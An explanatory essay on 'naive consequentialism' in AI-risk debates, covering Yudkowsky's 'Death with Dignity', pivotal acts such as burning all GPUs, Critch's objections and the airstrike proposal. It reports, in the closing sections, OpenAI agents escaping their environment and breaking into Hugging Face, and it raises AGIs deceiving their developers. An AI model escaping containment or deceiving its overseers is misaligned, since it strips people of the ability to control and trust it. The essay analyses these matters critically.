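# Naive consequentialism and arguments for drastic action against AI risk

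## What is naive consequentialism, and why should people who expect catastrophe not break ethical rules?

Consequentialism is the ethical view that an act's consequences alone make it right or wrong. In utilitarianism, the best-known version, the right act is the one that produces the greatest good for the greatest number. The usual rival is deontology, which holds that some acts, such as torturing an innocent person, are wrong whatever good would come of them. "Naive consequentialism" is a critical term for applying consequentialism badly, by acting on a crude count of an act's direct benefits while ignoring its indirect effects and one's own errors and biases.

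The term "naive consequentialism" comes up mainly in two overlapping communities. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. The rationalists are the community around LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate on AI risk. Many people in both expect companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental work, and then superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. They fear that superintelligence may kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk organisation, is among the most pessimistic. Both communities use "naive consequentialism" to mean concluding too quickly that such high stakes justify lying, sabotage or violence.

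Philosophers also use the term in a stricter sense that concerns motives. The EA Forum's *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism* defines a naive consequentialist as someone who thinks people should always be trying to perform the act with the best consequences. A sophisticated consequentialist thinks people should have whatever motives will in fact lead them to such acts, and plain honesty may do that better than constant calculation. In arguments about AI, the term mostly has its looser sense, in which the naive reasoner overlooks consequences that are indirect, delayed or hard to see.

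In "Death with Dignity", a LessWrong post from April 2022, Yudkowsky imagines asking people to rob a bank and give the money to the poor. Some immediately think of insurance costs, the chance of getting caught, the damage to reputations, life in a society without trust, and what would happen if everyone with a good cause did the same. They count all of these as bad consequences of the robbery. Others count only the help to the poor as a "consequence". They also feel the force of the other concerns, but treat them as objections to consequentialism, which they assume favours robbing the bank. Yudkowsky advises people who think this way to stop calculating and follow their ordinary sense of good and bad behaviour.

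The term became common after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had gone into business to earn money for EA causes. He was sentenced to 25 years for a fraud that took billions from customers and investors (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). His former colleague Caroline Ellison testified that he thought rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in utilitarianism (Weiss, *Caroline Ellison's latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes*, 2023).

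### Does the arithmetic forbid a lie?

The tempting argument for breaking ethical rules to prevent extinction is that extinction would kill 8 billion people and prevent all the lives that might have followed. Any act that makes it even slightly less likely therefore saves an enormous number of lives in expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The harm from a lie or a theft seems tiny by comparison. After the FTX collapse, one critic on the EA Forum cited a published estimate that spending $100 on protecting the long-term future could do as much good as saving a trillion lives, and replied that he would steal too if that were true.

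EA writers condemned the fraud immediately. In *We must be very clear* (2022), posted while the facts were still coming out, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that he would have refused to commit fraud even to send billions of dollars to effective causes. But can a consequentialist reach that answer by correctly calculating the consequences?

Suppose some campaigners are considering spreading false claims about an AI company. If the campaign works, it will cut the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, which would save 80 million lives in expectation out of 8 billion. They give it a 10% chance of working, so the expected number of lives saved is 8 million. A naive consequentialist would end the calculation there and spread the false claims.

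The campaigners may also get caught. Suppose exposure would discredit everyone who warns about AI and so raise the risk by 0.3 percentage points, a loss of 24 million expected lives. At a 50% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 12 million lives. Including this indirect consequence, or second-order effect, changes the campaign's expected result from a gain to a loss of 4 million lives.

Counting future generations would not change the sign back. If each percentage point stood for trillions of lives, the gain and the loss would both grow by the same factor. This is a flaw in the tempting argument. Huge stakes do outweigh the ordinary wrongness of the lie, but they magnify the harm it does to the cause as much as the help.

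If the campaigners hide their tracks better and the chance of exposure falls to 20%, the expected loss falls to 4.8 million and the campaign is worth plus 3.2 million. The lie has positive expected value whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three, even with second-order effects included. Considering indirect effects therefore gives the campaigners a reason to lie carefully, but doesn't rule out lying.

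### Distrusting one's own conclusions

An argument about the person doing the calculation fills this gap. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts with an evolutionary account of political revolutionaries. They sincerely believe they are better than the corrupt rulers they overthrow, but power then corrupts them too, because ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants. More generally, people believe they are acting for the good of the group, while other evolved tendencies turn the act to their own benefit. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". People can't see the corruption from the inside, because a power grab that would benefit them simply looks like the right thing to do.

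Yudkowsky's remedy is a rule that forbids cheating one's way to power, "even when it would provide a net benefit to the tribe". He deliberately writes "would" because, if the rule said "seems to", every would-be usurper would reply that in his own case the benefit is real. He proposes similar rules against murder and theft, and insists that adopting them is consistent with consequentialism. If people who reason that the end justifies the means tend to cause disasters, those consequences are a good reason not to reason that way.

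In the invented campaign, a small bias is enough to make a harmful lie look beneficial. If the chance of exposure is still 20%, but the campaigners' enthusiasm has led them to estimate a 10% chance of success when the true figure is 5%, the expected gain drops to 4 million. The expected loss is still 4.8 million, so the lie does harm on average. No one can measure such a probability to within a factor of two, and the people estimating it also want to run the campaign.

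Yudkowsky considers the philosopher's standard reply, a thought experiment in which killing one innocent person is certain to save five. He answers that a human being can never be that certain, but admits that this feels to him like a dodge, since people sometimes have to make terrible choices and every legal system accepts that it will jail some innocents. He also does not think the prohibitions are right in themselves. In his view, an AI that made well-calibrated estimates and had no inbuilt tendency to be corrupted by power would not need them.

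Bankman-Fried's own history suggests that knowing about second-order effects doesn't do much to stop someone from breaking the rules. In an online discussion in 2012, a decade before the collapse, he wrote that stealing is almost never justified in practice, because society cares about the rule and breaking it leads to things like jail. He had stated the sophisticated consequentialist answer correctly, but it left the decision to a calculation that he would later do himself, under pressure, with other people's money. (Ellison's testimony shows what she understood him to believe, which is not quite proof of why he did it.) The appeals court upheld his conviction in June 2026. As ABC News quoted the ruling, he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, however strongly he believed that he might return it.

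Jan Kulveit reaches a similar rule in *Deontology and virtue ethics as "effective theories" of consequentialist ethics* (2022) without assuming selfish motives. He argues that, because our minds are limited, the consequences of a single act are hard to compute and hard to check afterwards, while the results of following a rule many times are easier to compute and check. If a clever argument recommends breaking a sensible rule such as "do not lie", the most likely explanation is a mistake in the argument. He also dislikes the word "naive", because intelligent people who have spent a few hours on a problem will assume that it cannot mean them. He reports that he was most prone to such mistakes when consequentialism felt most obviously correct.

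### "Death with Dignity"

Kulveit had in mind an episode in which rapid progress in machine learning and Yudkowsky's pessimism about it had led some people to propose extreme acts, the kind that would include sabotaging other researchers' work. Yudkowsky had tried to prevent this in the same post where he expressed his pessimism.

Yudkowsky published the post on 1 April 2022, under a title announcing MIRI's new "Death with Dignity" strategy. In its last exchange, an imaginary questioner asks whether it is all an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky replies that of course it is, then tells the questioner to decide which world to live in by working out what is true. A MIRI colleague explained in a comment, which Yudkowsky had approved, that only the title and that closing answer were jokes. Yudkowsky did think that humanity would probably not survive, though this was not MIRI's official view. In a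 survey the year before, five MIRI researchers gave estimates of the danger ranging from 66% to 98%.

The post opens with a problem of motivation. Doubling a near-zero chance of survival leaves it near zero, so trying can seem pointless. Yudkowsky proposes a different goal, to help humanity "die with dignity", and measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, each extra unit, or bit, doubles the odds. A 1% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 99. One bit makes that 2 to 99, or about 2%. The same bit would lift a 50% chance to 67%, and getting from 1% to even odds takes between six and seven bits. Dignity in this sense means improving the chance of survival, not accepting death. Whatever raises the log odds also raises the probability, but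 measuring in log odds makes a useful project's contribution look significant even when survival remains unlikely.

Someone with a desperate plan that will almost certainly fail may still argue for acting as if it will work, because if it cannot work everyone is dead anyway. In expected value terms, all the value lies in the worlds where the plan succeeds, so one may as well assume that one lives there. The best of Yudkowsky's several replies is that people who assume away one unwelcome fact go on to assume away the next. He writes that if the argument were valid at all, a person could use it exactly once. Five such assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, describe a world with a probability of 1 in 3,125, and plans made for that world are of little use in the actual one.

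Yudkowsky adds that the schemes are usually worse than useless. Their inventors have already dismissed the objections with "otherwise we're doomed", so nobody has fixed the faults. The schemes also take resources from people doing sober work on the problem as it really is. He thinks that if humanity survived at all, it would be because experts turned out to be wrong about something in a helpful way, and people with resources and clear heads were able to use the opportunity. They couldn't do so if a scheme had already used up the money and credibility they needed.

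Yudkowsky claims that a plan which looks 40% likely to work in such an unfamiliar field actually has no chance, but he supports this only with comparisons to rocketry and computer security, not data. Discounting every plan this way would discourage good plans as well as bad ones, and there are signs that it did. Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, reports that a leading researcher in alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) said that hearing every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. Jeffrey Ladish accepts Yudkowsky's goal but thinks "dying with dignity" suggests a terminal patient who has stopped fighting. He prefers "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind works out which unlikely draws could still win the game, and plays so as to benefit if one of them comes.

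Commenters quickly saw the danger in this. A card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. People will therefore play to whichever outs they have thought of, and may wreck others without noticing. One commenter pointed out that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few readers moved to rash action could do more harm than many re-energized readers do good. Ladish called the concern legitimate. His partial answer, which offers little reassurance, was that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and he cited Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas.

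In the second half of the post, Yudkowsky concedes that there might be something to discuss if breaking a moral rule would really save the world, but he sees no point in breaking one if everyone dies anyway. He describes himself as relatively safe to be around while the world is ending, because he would do nothing extreme and unethical unless it would work, and he is sure that no such act would. People who think otherwise remind him of film villains explaining a grand plan to an audience that can see why it will fail.

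A commenter tested this by bringing up unethical last resorts, while conceding that the odds were low. Yudkowsky asked whether the plan was really to do the bad thing and then, almost certainly, have everybody die even if it worked. He told the commenter to step back and "not injure the reputations" of people gathering resources and watching for a real opening. He evidently did not object to long odds alone, because when asked about enhancing human intelligence instead, he doubted that there was time but favoured starting anyway, as "a bit more dignified".

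The refusal depends, though, on a forecast that drastic acts will fail, and Yudkowsky says outright that he is not promising to play nice. A reader who shares his fear but has more confidence in a particular plan, such as sabotage or a single decisive act with advanced AI, loses this reason for restraint just when it is needed. The 2008 argument holds up better here because it gives that reader a reason to distrust that confidence.

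### Lies, and the case for them

Yudkowsky has an argument against lying that depends on neither doom nor bias. His questioner suggests telling everyone that things are fine, which would keep people calm and bring in money for the right side. Yudkowsky answers that if good people lie, their words stop working as signals. A warning is useful only if listeners think it is more likely to come when there is danger than when there is none. Once they know that the people giving warnings will say whatever helps the cause, they learn nothing from the warnings. Good people then lose their means of coordinating with others and with each other. This loss would matter most if a real chance of survival appeared, because someone would have to persuade many people to act on it quickly, and those who had spent years deceiving them would be in no position to do so.

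A LessWrong post from October 2025 rejects this whole approach. It calls "naive consequentialism" a thought-terminating cliché, a phrase people use to end a discussion, and argues that the bias Yudkowsky describes may run the other way. Its example is a rationalist who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone and whose honest warnings have failed. Someone makes a convincing case that the best way to slow AI down is to publish alarming articles about its water use, electricity use and carbon emissions. The rationalist finds these points unpersuasive and the idea of arguing for them repugnant. While a would-be dictator stands to gain power by breaking the rules, a writer of misleading op-eds would gain little, lose a cherished self-image as a lover of truth, and face the harsh judgement that most people reserve for rule-breakers. The rationalist may therefore be biased towards honesty, in which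 case "distrust yourself" is no argument for keeping the rule.

LessWrong readers voted the post down to a score of minus 3, but its point is sound, and Yudkowsky had more or less granted it in 2008. He imagined creatures with the opposite bias to humans, who overestimate the harm that their self-serving acts do to others. They would need the rule "the ends do not prohibit the means", or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. The rule a mind needs therefore depends on the direction in which it tends to err. Yudkowsky appeals to history to show which way humans err, but he cites no figures, and his critic has only an intuition about an imaginary op-ed writer.

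Yudkowsky's position still has some support, because motives other than personal gain can also distort judgement. People who feel helpless in the face of catastrophe badly want something to do, and in "Death with Dignity" he describes clever schemes as an escape from unpleasant thoughts. The op-ed writer whose honest warnings have failed is in that position.

The signal argument goes further, because it applies whichever way the writer is biased. If people worried about extinction are found to have published environmental claims they did not believe, readers will reasonably wonder whether they believe their claims about extinction. The strength of this argument depends on the chance of exposure, and in the earlier calculation the lie was still worth telling at 20%. But that calculation covered one campaign, and an argument good enough to persuade one worried person will persuade others. Suppose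 that ten groups each run the hypothetical campaign, each with a 20% chance of exposure, and that a single exposure makes the public disbelieve all ten. The chance that none is exposed is about 11%, so the combined expected gain falls from 80 million to fewer than 9 million. The expected loss is about 21 million, even counting the damage to the cause only once, so the ten campaigns together do more harm than good, although each would have been worth running alone.

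This argument applies to public deception by people whose influence depends on being believed, including the op-eds. It applies much less to a private lie that no one could trace, told once by someone who has no public influence. In such cases the critic can fairly ask us to weigh the particular act and the harm of being wrong in either direction, and calling that request naive does not answer it.

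## Should whoever builds safe AGI first use it to stop everyone else?

Yudkowsky refused to do anything extreme and unethical because he predicted it would fail. Yet for years he thought humanity's survival would probably require one drastic act. A careful group would build AGI first, make it safe enough to use, and use it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. This is usually called a "pivotal act".

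*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* points out that Yudkowsky defined the term more broadly, as any action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He set the bar high so that people could not call every useful project pivotal. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but would not qualify, while raising it from 10% to 90% would. A pivotal act need not involve attacking anyone. In one of his examples, an AI helps to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives them time to solve alignment. But most people learned the term from context, and it came to mean forcibly shutting down all other AGI projects. The dispute is mainly about that narrower sense.

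### The case for acting alone

In a September 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky predicted that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a few groups had AGI. During that period, they could all choose not to make it dangerously powerful. After that, he expected too many others to have it, and one reckless project would be enough to kill everyone.

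The first group cannot remove this danger by being careful itself. If each later project has a 5% chance of causing extinction, independently of the others, then ten projects carry a combined risk of about 40%, and thirty a risk of nearly 80%. The combined risk keeps rising with each new project unless somebody stops further projects.

Yudkowsky argued that stopping everyone else from building AGI takes advanced AI, because if people could do it without AI they could do it today, and he knew of no way to. In a passage that the AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he says that this takes a lot of power, so an AI able to do it would not be safe merely by being weak.

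A later version of the argument does not require the other AGIs to be misaligned. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd supposes that AGIs will take orders from whoever controls them. If many people each control an AGI, any of them can improve theirs in secret and attack, and whoever attacks first probably wins. Everyone would be better off with peace, but anyone who waits for it risks being attacked first. Herd thinks the first groups to control AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before this happens, even if it is risky.

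Yudkowsky's standard example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run most AI systems. In the 2021 version, self-replicating nanoscale machines spread through the open air and melt every GPU and nothing else. He did not think this was the best option, because machines loose in the open world would need an enormous amount of alignment work. He had in mind an easier act that he did not name. Both acts lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas acceptable in mainstream politics. He used the GPU example to show how powerful and shocking an adequate act would have to be, and if anyone was outraged, he could truthfully say that he did not plan to do it.

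Other people were less careful about the distinction. Critch met people at EA and rationalist events who said that some lab should melt all the chip factories as soon as it got AGI. When he pressed them, some said they were exaggerating, but at least a dozen were serious.

### Critch's objections

In his 2022 critique, Critch used "forcibly" to mean by methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. His examples were hacking competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, flooding the media with generated campaigns against them, and demonstrating some frightening power and then bargaining with them.

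Critch first argues that intending to stop everyone else would harm an institution years before it had any AGI to use. It would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other organisations would notice and stop cooperating. As the staff grew, their sense of "us against the world" would weaken, and they would start to suspect newcomers with more conventional opinions of disloyalty. If the team obtained a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves or shut it down. Critch later added a worry for the chief executive, that employees willing to break into other companies for the greater good might also steal a copy of the AGI and use it against their employer.

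These are predictions about organisations, and Critch offers no historical cases to support them. Armies and intelligence services recruit people for hostile work and mostly keep them under control. But they have legal authority and a chain of command that outsiders recognise, and a private lab planning to sabotage its competitors would have neither.

Critch then argues that the danger from other AGI projects doesn't imply that the first developer must destroy their hardware. He agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that one of those projects will probably cause it eventually if the world lets them keep running. But on the way to AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed such things were possible. Those outsiders can help bring in regulation. The argument for a pivotal act leaves them out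 because it rests on the assumption that the developer has to do everything itself.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulses that don't need a nuclear explosion, in case an AGI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. His remaining objection is to AGI developers planning such attacks. An AGI that carried out or even recommended one might be deceiving them. The plan would also leak as staff changed jobs, and rivals who feared for their property or safety would race harder and take more risks.

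The little historical evidence on racing is about MIRI. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai argues that MIRI's plan, around 2013, to build a world-altering AI predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. Some readers disputed that MIRI had ever planned to take over the world, and Dai softened the wording. Steven Byrnes, replying partly as devil's advocate, suspects that DeepMind's founders expected MIRI to fail and did not see it as a competitor. He distinguishes the plan from Yudkowsky's public warnings, which may well have drawn people into the field. If Byrnes is right, a plan provokes racing only when rivals think the planner could carry it out, as they would with a leading lab.

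The racing would also do harm whether or not the lab ever acted. Suppose a lab has a 20% chance of being first, and a 50% chance that its AGI is then safe enough to use. The plan can then work as intended in only 10% of cases. If it cuts the risk of extinction in those cases from 80% to 20%, it lowers the overall risk by 6 percentage points. Pursuing the plan does more harm than good if it adds more than about 7 points to the risk in the other 90% of cases. This calculation favours the plan, because it assumes that a lab with an unsafe AGI will realise it is unsafe and hold back.

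### One act or many

Critch still wanted humanity to pursue a large change of course, and in his follow-up post he proposed doing so through "pivotal processes", in which many institutions and states each bring about part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system" that combines a far more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters that physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed the emitters and installed them in their own jurisdictions. Critch admits that a process is harder to coordinate and may fail. He thinks it is safer because it does not change the whole world at once, and more practical because nobody has to fear that one lab is about to impose a drastic change on everyone.

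Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer on Earth, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary, and that a proposal easily sounds less scary when the steps leading to it are vague. Another commenter asked what the immune system would do about a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia, and how often it would fire by mistake. Yudkowsky's criticism of the immune system is hard to answer, and spreading an act over many institutions does not make it gentle. But his demand for detail applies equally to the act he had in mind and would not name.

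One of his MIRI colleagues welcomed processes but objected to shunning the concept of a pivotal act, because people who believe one is necessary will then hide their real views. Even someone who sees only a 10% chance of needing one should want the options examined openly beforehand. For the same reason, a lab can only partly avoid Critch's objection by forming no plan until it is ahead. The lab would provoke less fear along the way, but it would then have to improvise an extremely dangerous operation in a few months.

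The colleague also distinguished two meanings of "safer". When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they made it less likely that a bad test would hurt someone, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. A committee that slows down the most careful AGI project may also do more harm than it prevents if a careless project is close behind. But the comparison works only if the careful project really is safe, which its own staff are badly placed to judge.

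Some critics doubted the whole idea of heroic acts. One challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years, and compared AI to a nuclear power station, where safety comes mostly from many layers of protection. The MIRI colleague replied that AGI is new, and that a general rule about complex systems can't establish whether AGI is an exception. The rule doesn't settle the matter, but if AGI is so unlike anything before it, nobody should be very confident that there will be a short period when one decisive act is both possible and necessary. The colleague gave processes roughly a 2 to 5% chance of being how the future is saved, if it is saved, and his critic gave planned pivotal acts about the same chance.

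### From pivotal acts to treaties

MIRI has since changed its strategy. MIRI (2024) explained that it had until recently put much more hope in using aligned AI to deal with the spread of AGI than in an international agreement to halt progress, because such an agreement had seemed so difficult. It then lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. Meanwhile, the release of ChatGPT and the public discussion that followed made policymakers more receptive than it had expected. By May 2024, its stated objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide.

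MIRI now rejects the race that a pivotal act would require. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider on the website of their 2025 book whether *it is smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead*, and answer "No." They argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what its builders intend, so it does not matter whose intentions are good. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI report, applies the same judgement to governments. It considers a path in which the United States races ahead and then asserts control over AI development worldwide, which is close to a pivotal act by a state. The report finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every path except building an "off switch" and halting.

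MIRI bases its position on the state of alignment research. It has not adopted Critch's view that a lab has no business acting alone, so its argument gives little reason to hold back to someone convinced that a particular AGI is safe. MIRI has also not given up on pivotal acts in the original, broad sense, since an international ban would count as one, as a LessWrong commenter observed.

In 2022, Critch was comforted that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to support forcibly stopping their rivals. In 2026, many people at the leading labs were publicly asking for limits that would also bind their own employers. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment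 and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). A company that believes this does not have the safe AGI that a pivotal act requires.

However, public statements are weak evidence of private plans. The New York legislator Alex Bores responded that technology companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. A lab that planned to use its lead against rivals would also have good reason to keep quiet, since Critch's own argument implies that announcing the plan would alarm them.

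### What if governments are shown the evidence and do nothing?

Critch's alternative depends on outsiders responding to demonstrations, and by September 2026 they had seen some alarming ones. OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had paused part of its frontier development. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still told an interviewer, "We can't pause", because he said China would not. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe the treaty they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they concede that the political will does not yet exist.

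That doesn't show that Critch was wrong. Early demonstrations won over many of the people he hoped to reach, and MIRI was surprised by how well they worked. There are also now detailed proposals for the kind of process he had in mind. Under one, covered by Axios in *First look* (2026), the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries developing superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Bessent's premise is also open to dispute, since a memo MIRI updated in October 2026 collects Chinese statements that MIRI interprets as a consistent willingness to engage on AI governance.

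But if governments never act, Critch's way of avoiding the inference mostly fails, because officials would ignore the evidence a developer showed them. His proposal that someone else should hold the emergency powers also becomes impractical, since nobody else is willing to hold them. His argument that the intention itself does damage still applies. Rivals would fear a lab that planned to attack them whether or not governments acted, and would probably fear it more if they couldn't expect the state to protect them. The AGI itself might also still be deceptive. These are large drawbacks, but someone who is sure that everyone will otherwise die could still accept them. That person would have to be confident both that the world is doomed unless they act and that their own AGI is safe, and the argument for distrusting one's own conclusions applies fully to anyone who concludes that they should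 take control.

### Acting for people who have not agreed

Nearly all the arguments so far concern consequences. Racing, distrust, rash decisions, deceptive AGI and slow committees matter because they affect the chance of survival, and better evidence could in principle settle by how much. If a lab somehow knew that its AGI was safe and that the act would work, those objections would no longer apply, but the lab would still be destroying other people's property and deciding the future of billions of people who had never given it that authority.

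Dai argues that most of the world, if informed, would not have trusted MIRI or any similar group to build a world-altering AI, so such a group would have had to break widely held ethical constraints. Byrnes answers that the plan was always very bad, and that its defenders thought every alternative was worse. He thinks a more democratic project would deserve credit for its procedure, but he would not expect a better outcome from it, and it too would expose everyone to a risk that most people do not want.

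This reply is fair as a point about consequences, since listing a plan's faults doesn't show that another plan is better. But it doesn't answer the objection about consent, which would hold even if the plan had the best expected outcome. A stronger reply for defenders of a pivotal act is that the projects it would stop are also gambling with the lives of people who never agreed to it, and we ordinarily allow someone to use force to protect others from such a threat. But that permission doesn't cover a rescuer who endangers the same people. A lab that uses an AGI it cannot prove safe imposes the same risk on everyone that it accuses its rivals of imposing. And if governments have seen the evidence and refused to act, that doesn't give the lab the authority to act instead.

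## Is a call for airstrikes on illegal data centres a call for violence?

Governments have a recognised authority to use force that private labs lack, and in March 2023 Yudkowsky asked them to use it. An open letter had just called on AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In a TIME article on 29 March, he described what he thought humanity would have to do to survive.

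He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the long computations that produce the most powerful models, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. The cap would fall over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power.

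The controversial part was the proposed enforcement. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should say openly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. Allied nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

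### What readers took him to say

VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept researching AI. Futurism quoted his airstrike sentence accurately, but said he wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", a phrase he had not written. Yudkowsky later complained that some of his opponents had invented quotations in which he called for "bombing" or "nuking" data centres.

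It is wrong to describe the proposal as "nuking" data centres. In a note of 31 March, included in a repost of the TIME article, Yudkowsky explained that the strike would use conventional weapons, and that the nuclear risk came from possible retaliation by the country it hit. He supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. "Bombing data centres" is more accurate, but it leaves out who would do the bombing and under what conditions, so a last resort for governments sounds like advice to individuals.

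Yudkowsky's wording made the first mistake easier to make. In an article he had been given one day to write, he ranked preventing AI extinction above preventing "a full nuclear exchange" without saying who would fire first. A careful reader could still work out what he meant. One hostile critic on the EA Forum was essentially right in concluding that he must mean threatening to bomb data centres in nuclear-armed countries, though the critic invited correction.

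Yudkowsky's article came up at a White House press briefing and divided the EA Forum, where both sides invoked naive consequentialism. One defender used the charge to separate his proposal from reckless schemes, saying that the need for "treaties with teeth" did not justify "naively consequentialist" ideas that sounded similarly extreme, and referred people to "Death with Dignity". A critic answered that the article went well beyond enforcing a treaty, because it threatened countries that had never signed one, and that "with teeth" was a vague way of saying war. Another commenter thought the article itself showed why people needed to reject naive utilitarianism.

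One forum user tested whether the article would alienate outsiders by showing it to four friends with no connection to EA or AI. All four favoured slowing down or adding safeguards, though two found the article overwrought. The sample was small and drawn from one sympathetic reader's friends, but the reactions were milder than many commenters had feared.

### Force that people can avoid

Yudkowsky first replied, on 30 March, that all law depends on force. He argued that people who defy a law go to jail, and that an effective treaty may require sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people. He cited George Orwell's warning that governments win support for brutal policies by using euphemisms to hide the harm they do. He said that stating the harm openly helped honest opponents argue that the treaty was not worth it.

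He gave his fullest defence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He argues that what matters is whether people can predict and avoid force. In a well-run state, force comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn. Someone who pays their taxes knows that the police will not shoot them for tax evasion. Laws can still be terribly unjust, but people living under them can at least stay out of danger. He thinks "violence" in ordinary speech means force that can come from anyone at any time.

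An AI ban would need state force behind it because it has to hold everywhere. Yudkowsky would let customers decide for themselves about a product that endangers only them, and let different cities try different rules for one that endangers bystanders, as cigarette smoke does. But a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people on the other side of the planet, so he thinks only an international agreement can deal with it. An airstrike on an illegal data centre would protect a ban already in effect almost everywhere, whereas a lone attacker who destroyed one data centre would leave all the others running.

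Yudkowsky also argues that stating a threat plainly makes it less likely to have to be carried out. In his example, North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He says diplomats should tell North Korea that the United States and China are terrified, and that they will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless it shuts down. If North Korea refused, he thinks the two countries should strike. He doubts that it would respond with nuclear weapons, because that would end badly for it, but he would not let the possibility stop the strike. He cites a historical view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook the polite language of British warnings for weakness.

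This argument for plain speaking holds even if he is wrong about AI. As he pointed out in 2023, if a coalition believes that a data centre threatens everyone and will attack it, it is dangerous for the other side to think the coalition is bluffing. But a coalition that has publicly threatened to strike would lose credibility by backing down, so clear threats probably make confrontations rarer but harder to stop once they begin.

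### Countries that never signed

A country that signs the treaty and then builds a secret data centre has broken a rule it accepted, but a country that never signed accepted no such rule. Yudkowsky conceded in 2023 that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that a declared intention to strike outsiders would be "extraordinary". He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. But the UN Security Council unanimously condemned that strike as a violation of the UN Charter, so it shows that states sometimes carry out such strikes, not that they have a right to.

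Predictability does not remove this objection. A protection racket can also be predictable and avoidable, if shopkeepers who pay on time are left alone. A tax is different because it is set through a process that people broadly accept for making rules, and countries outside the treaty would have had no such process. An EA Forum critic imagined foreign powers threatening to bomb Uganda, under a treaty it had never joined, for building an AI to find a cure for a local disease.

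Yudkowsky's better answer is self-defence, which defenders of a pivotal act can also invoke. Self-defence would justify a strike on a country about to release something that could kill everyone, whether or not that country had signed, but it would justify striking Uganda's medical project only if that project was dangerous too. The coalition would need good evidence of the danger, and the country it threatened might sincerely disagree.

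The TIME article called for states to threaten war, and in some circumstances to start one. Yudkowsky is right to object when people confuse this with encouraging private attacks. But "lawful" describes action against a signatory that cheats much better than an attack on a state that never signed.

### The risk of nuclear war

VICE argued that if China or the United States bombed a data centre on the other's soil, it would start a war, "full stop". That is probably true, but Yudkowsky wanted both countries inside the agreement. The objection is stronger if another major nuclear power stays out, and he said that the allies should be ready to strike even if that power was Russia.

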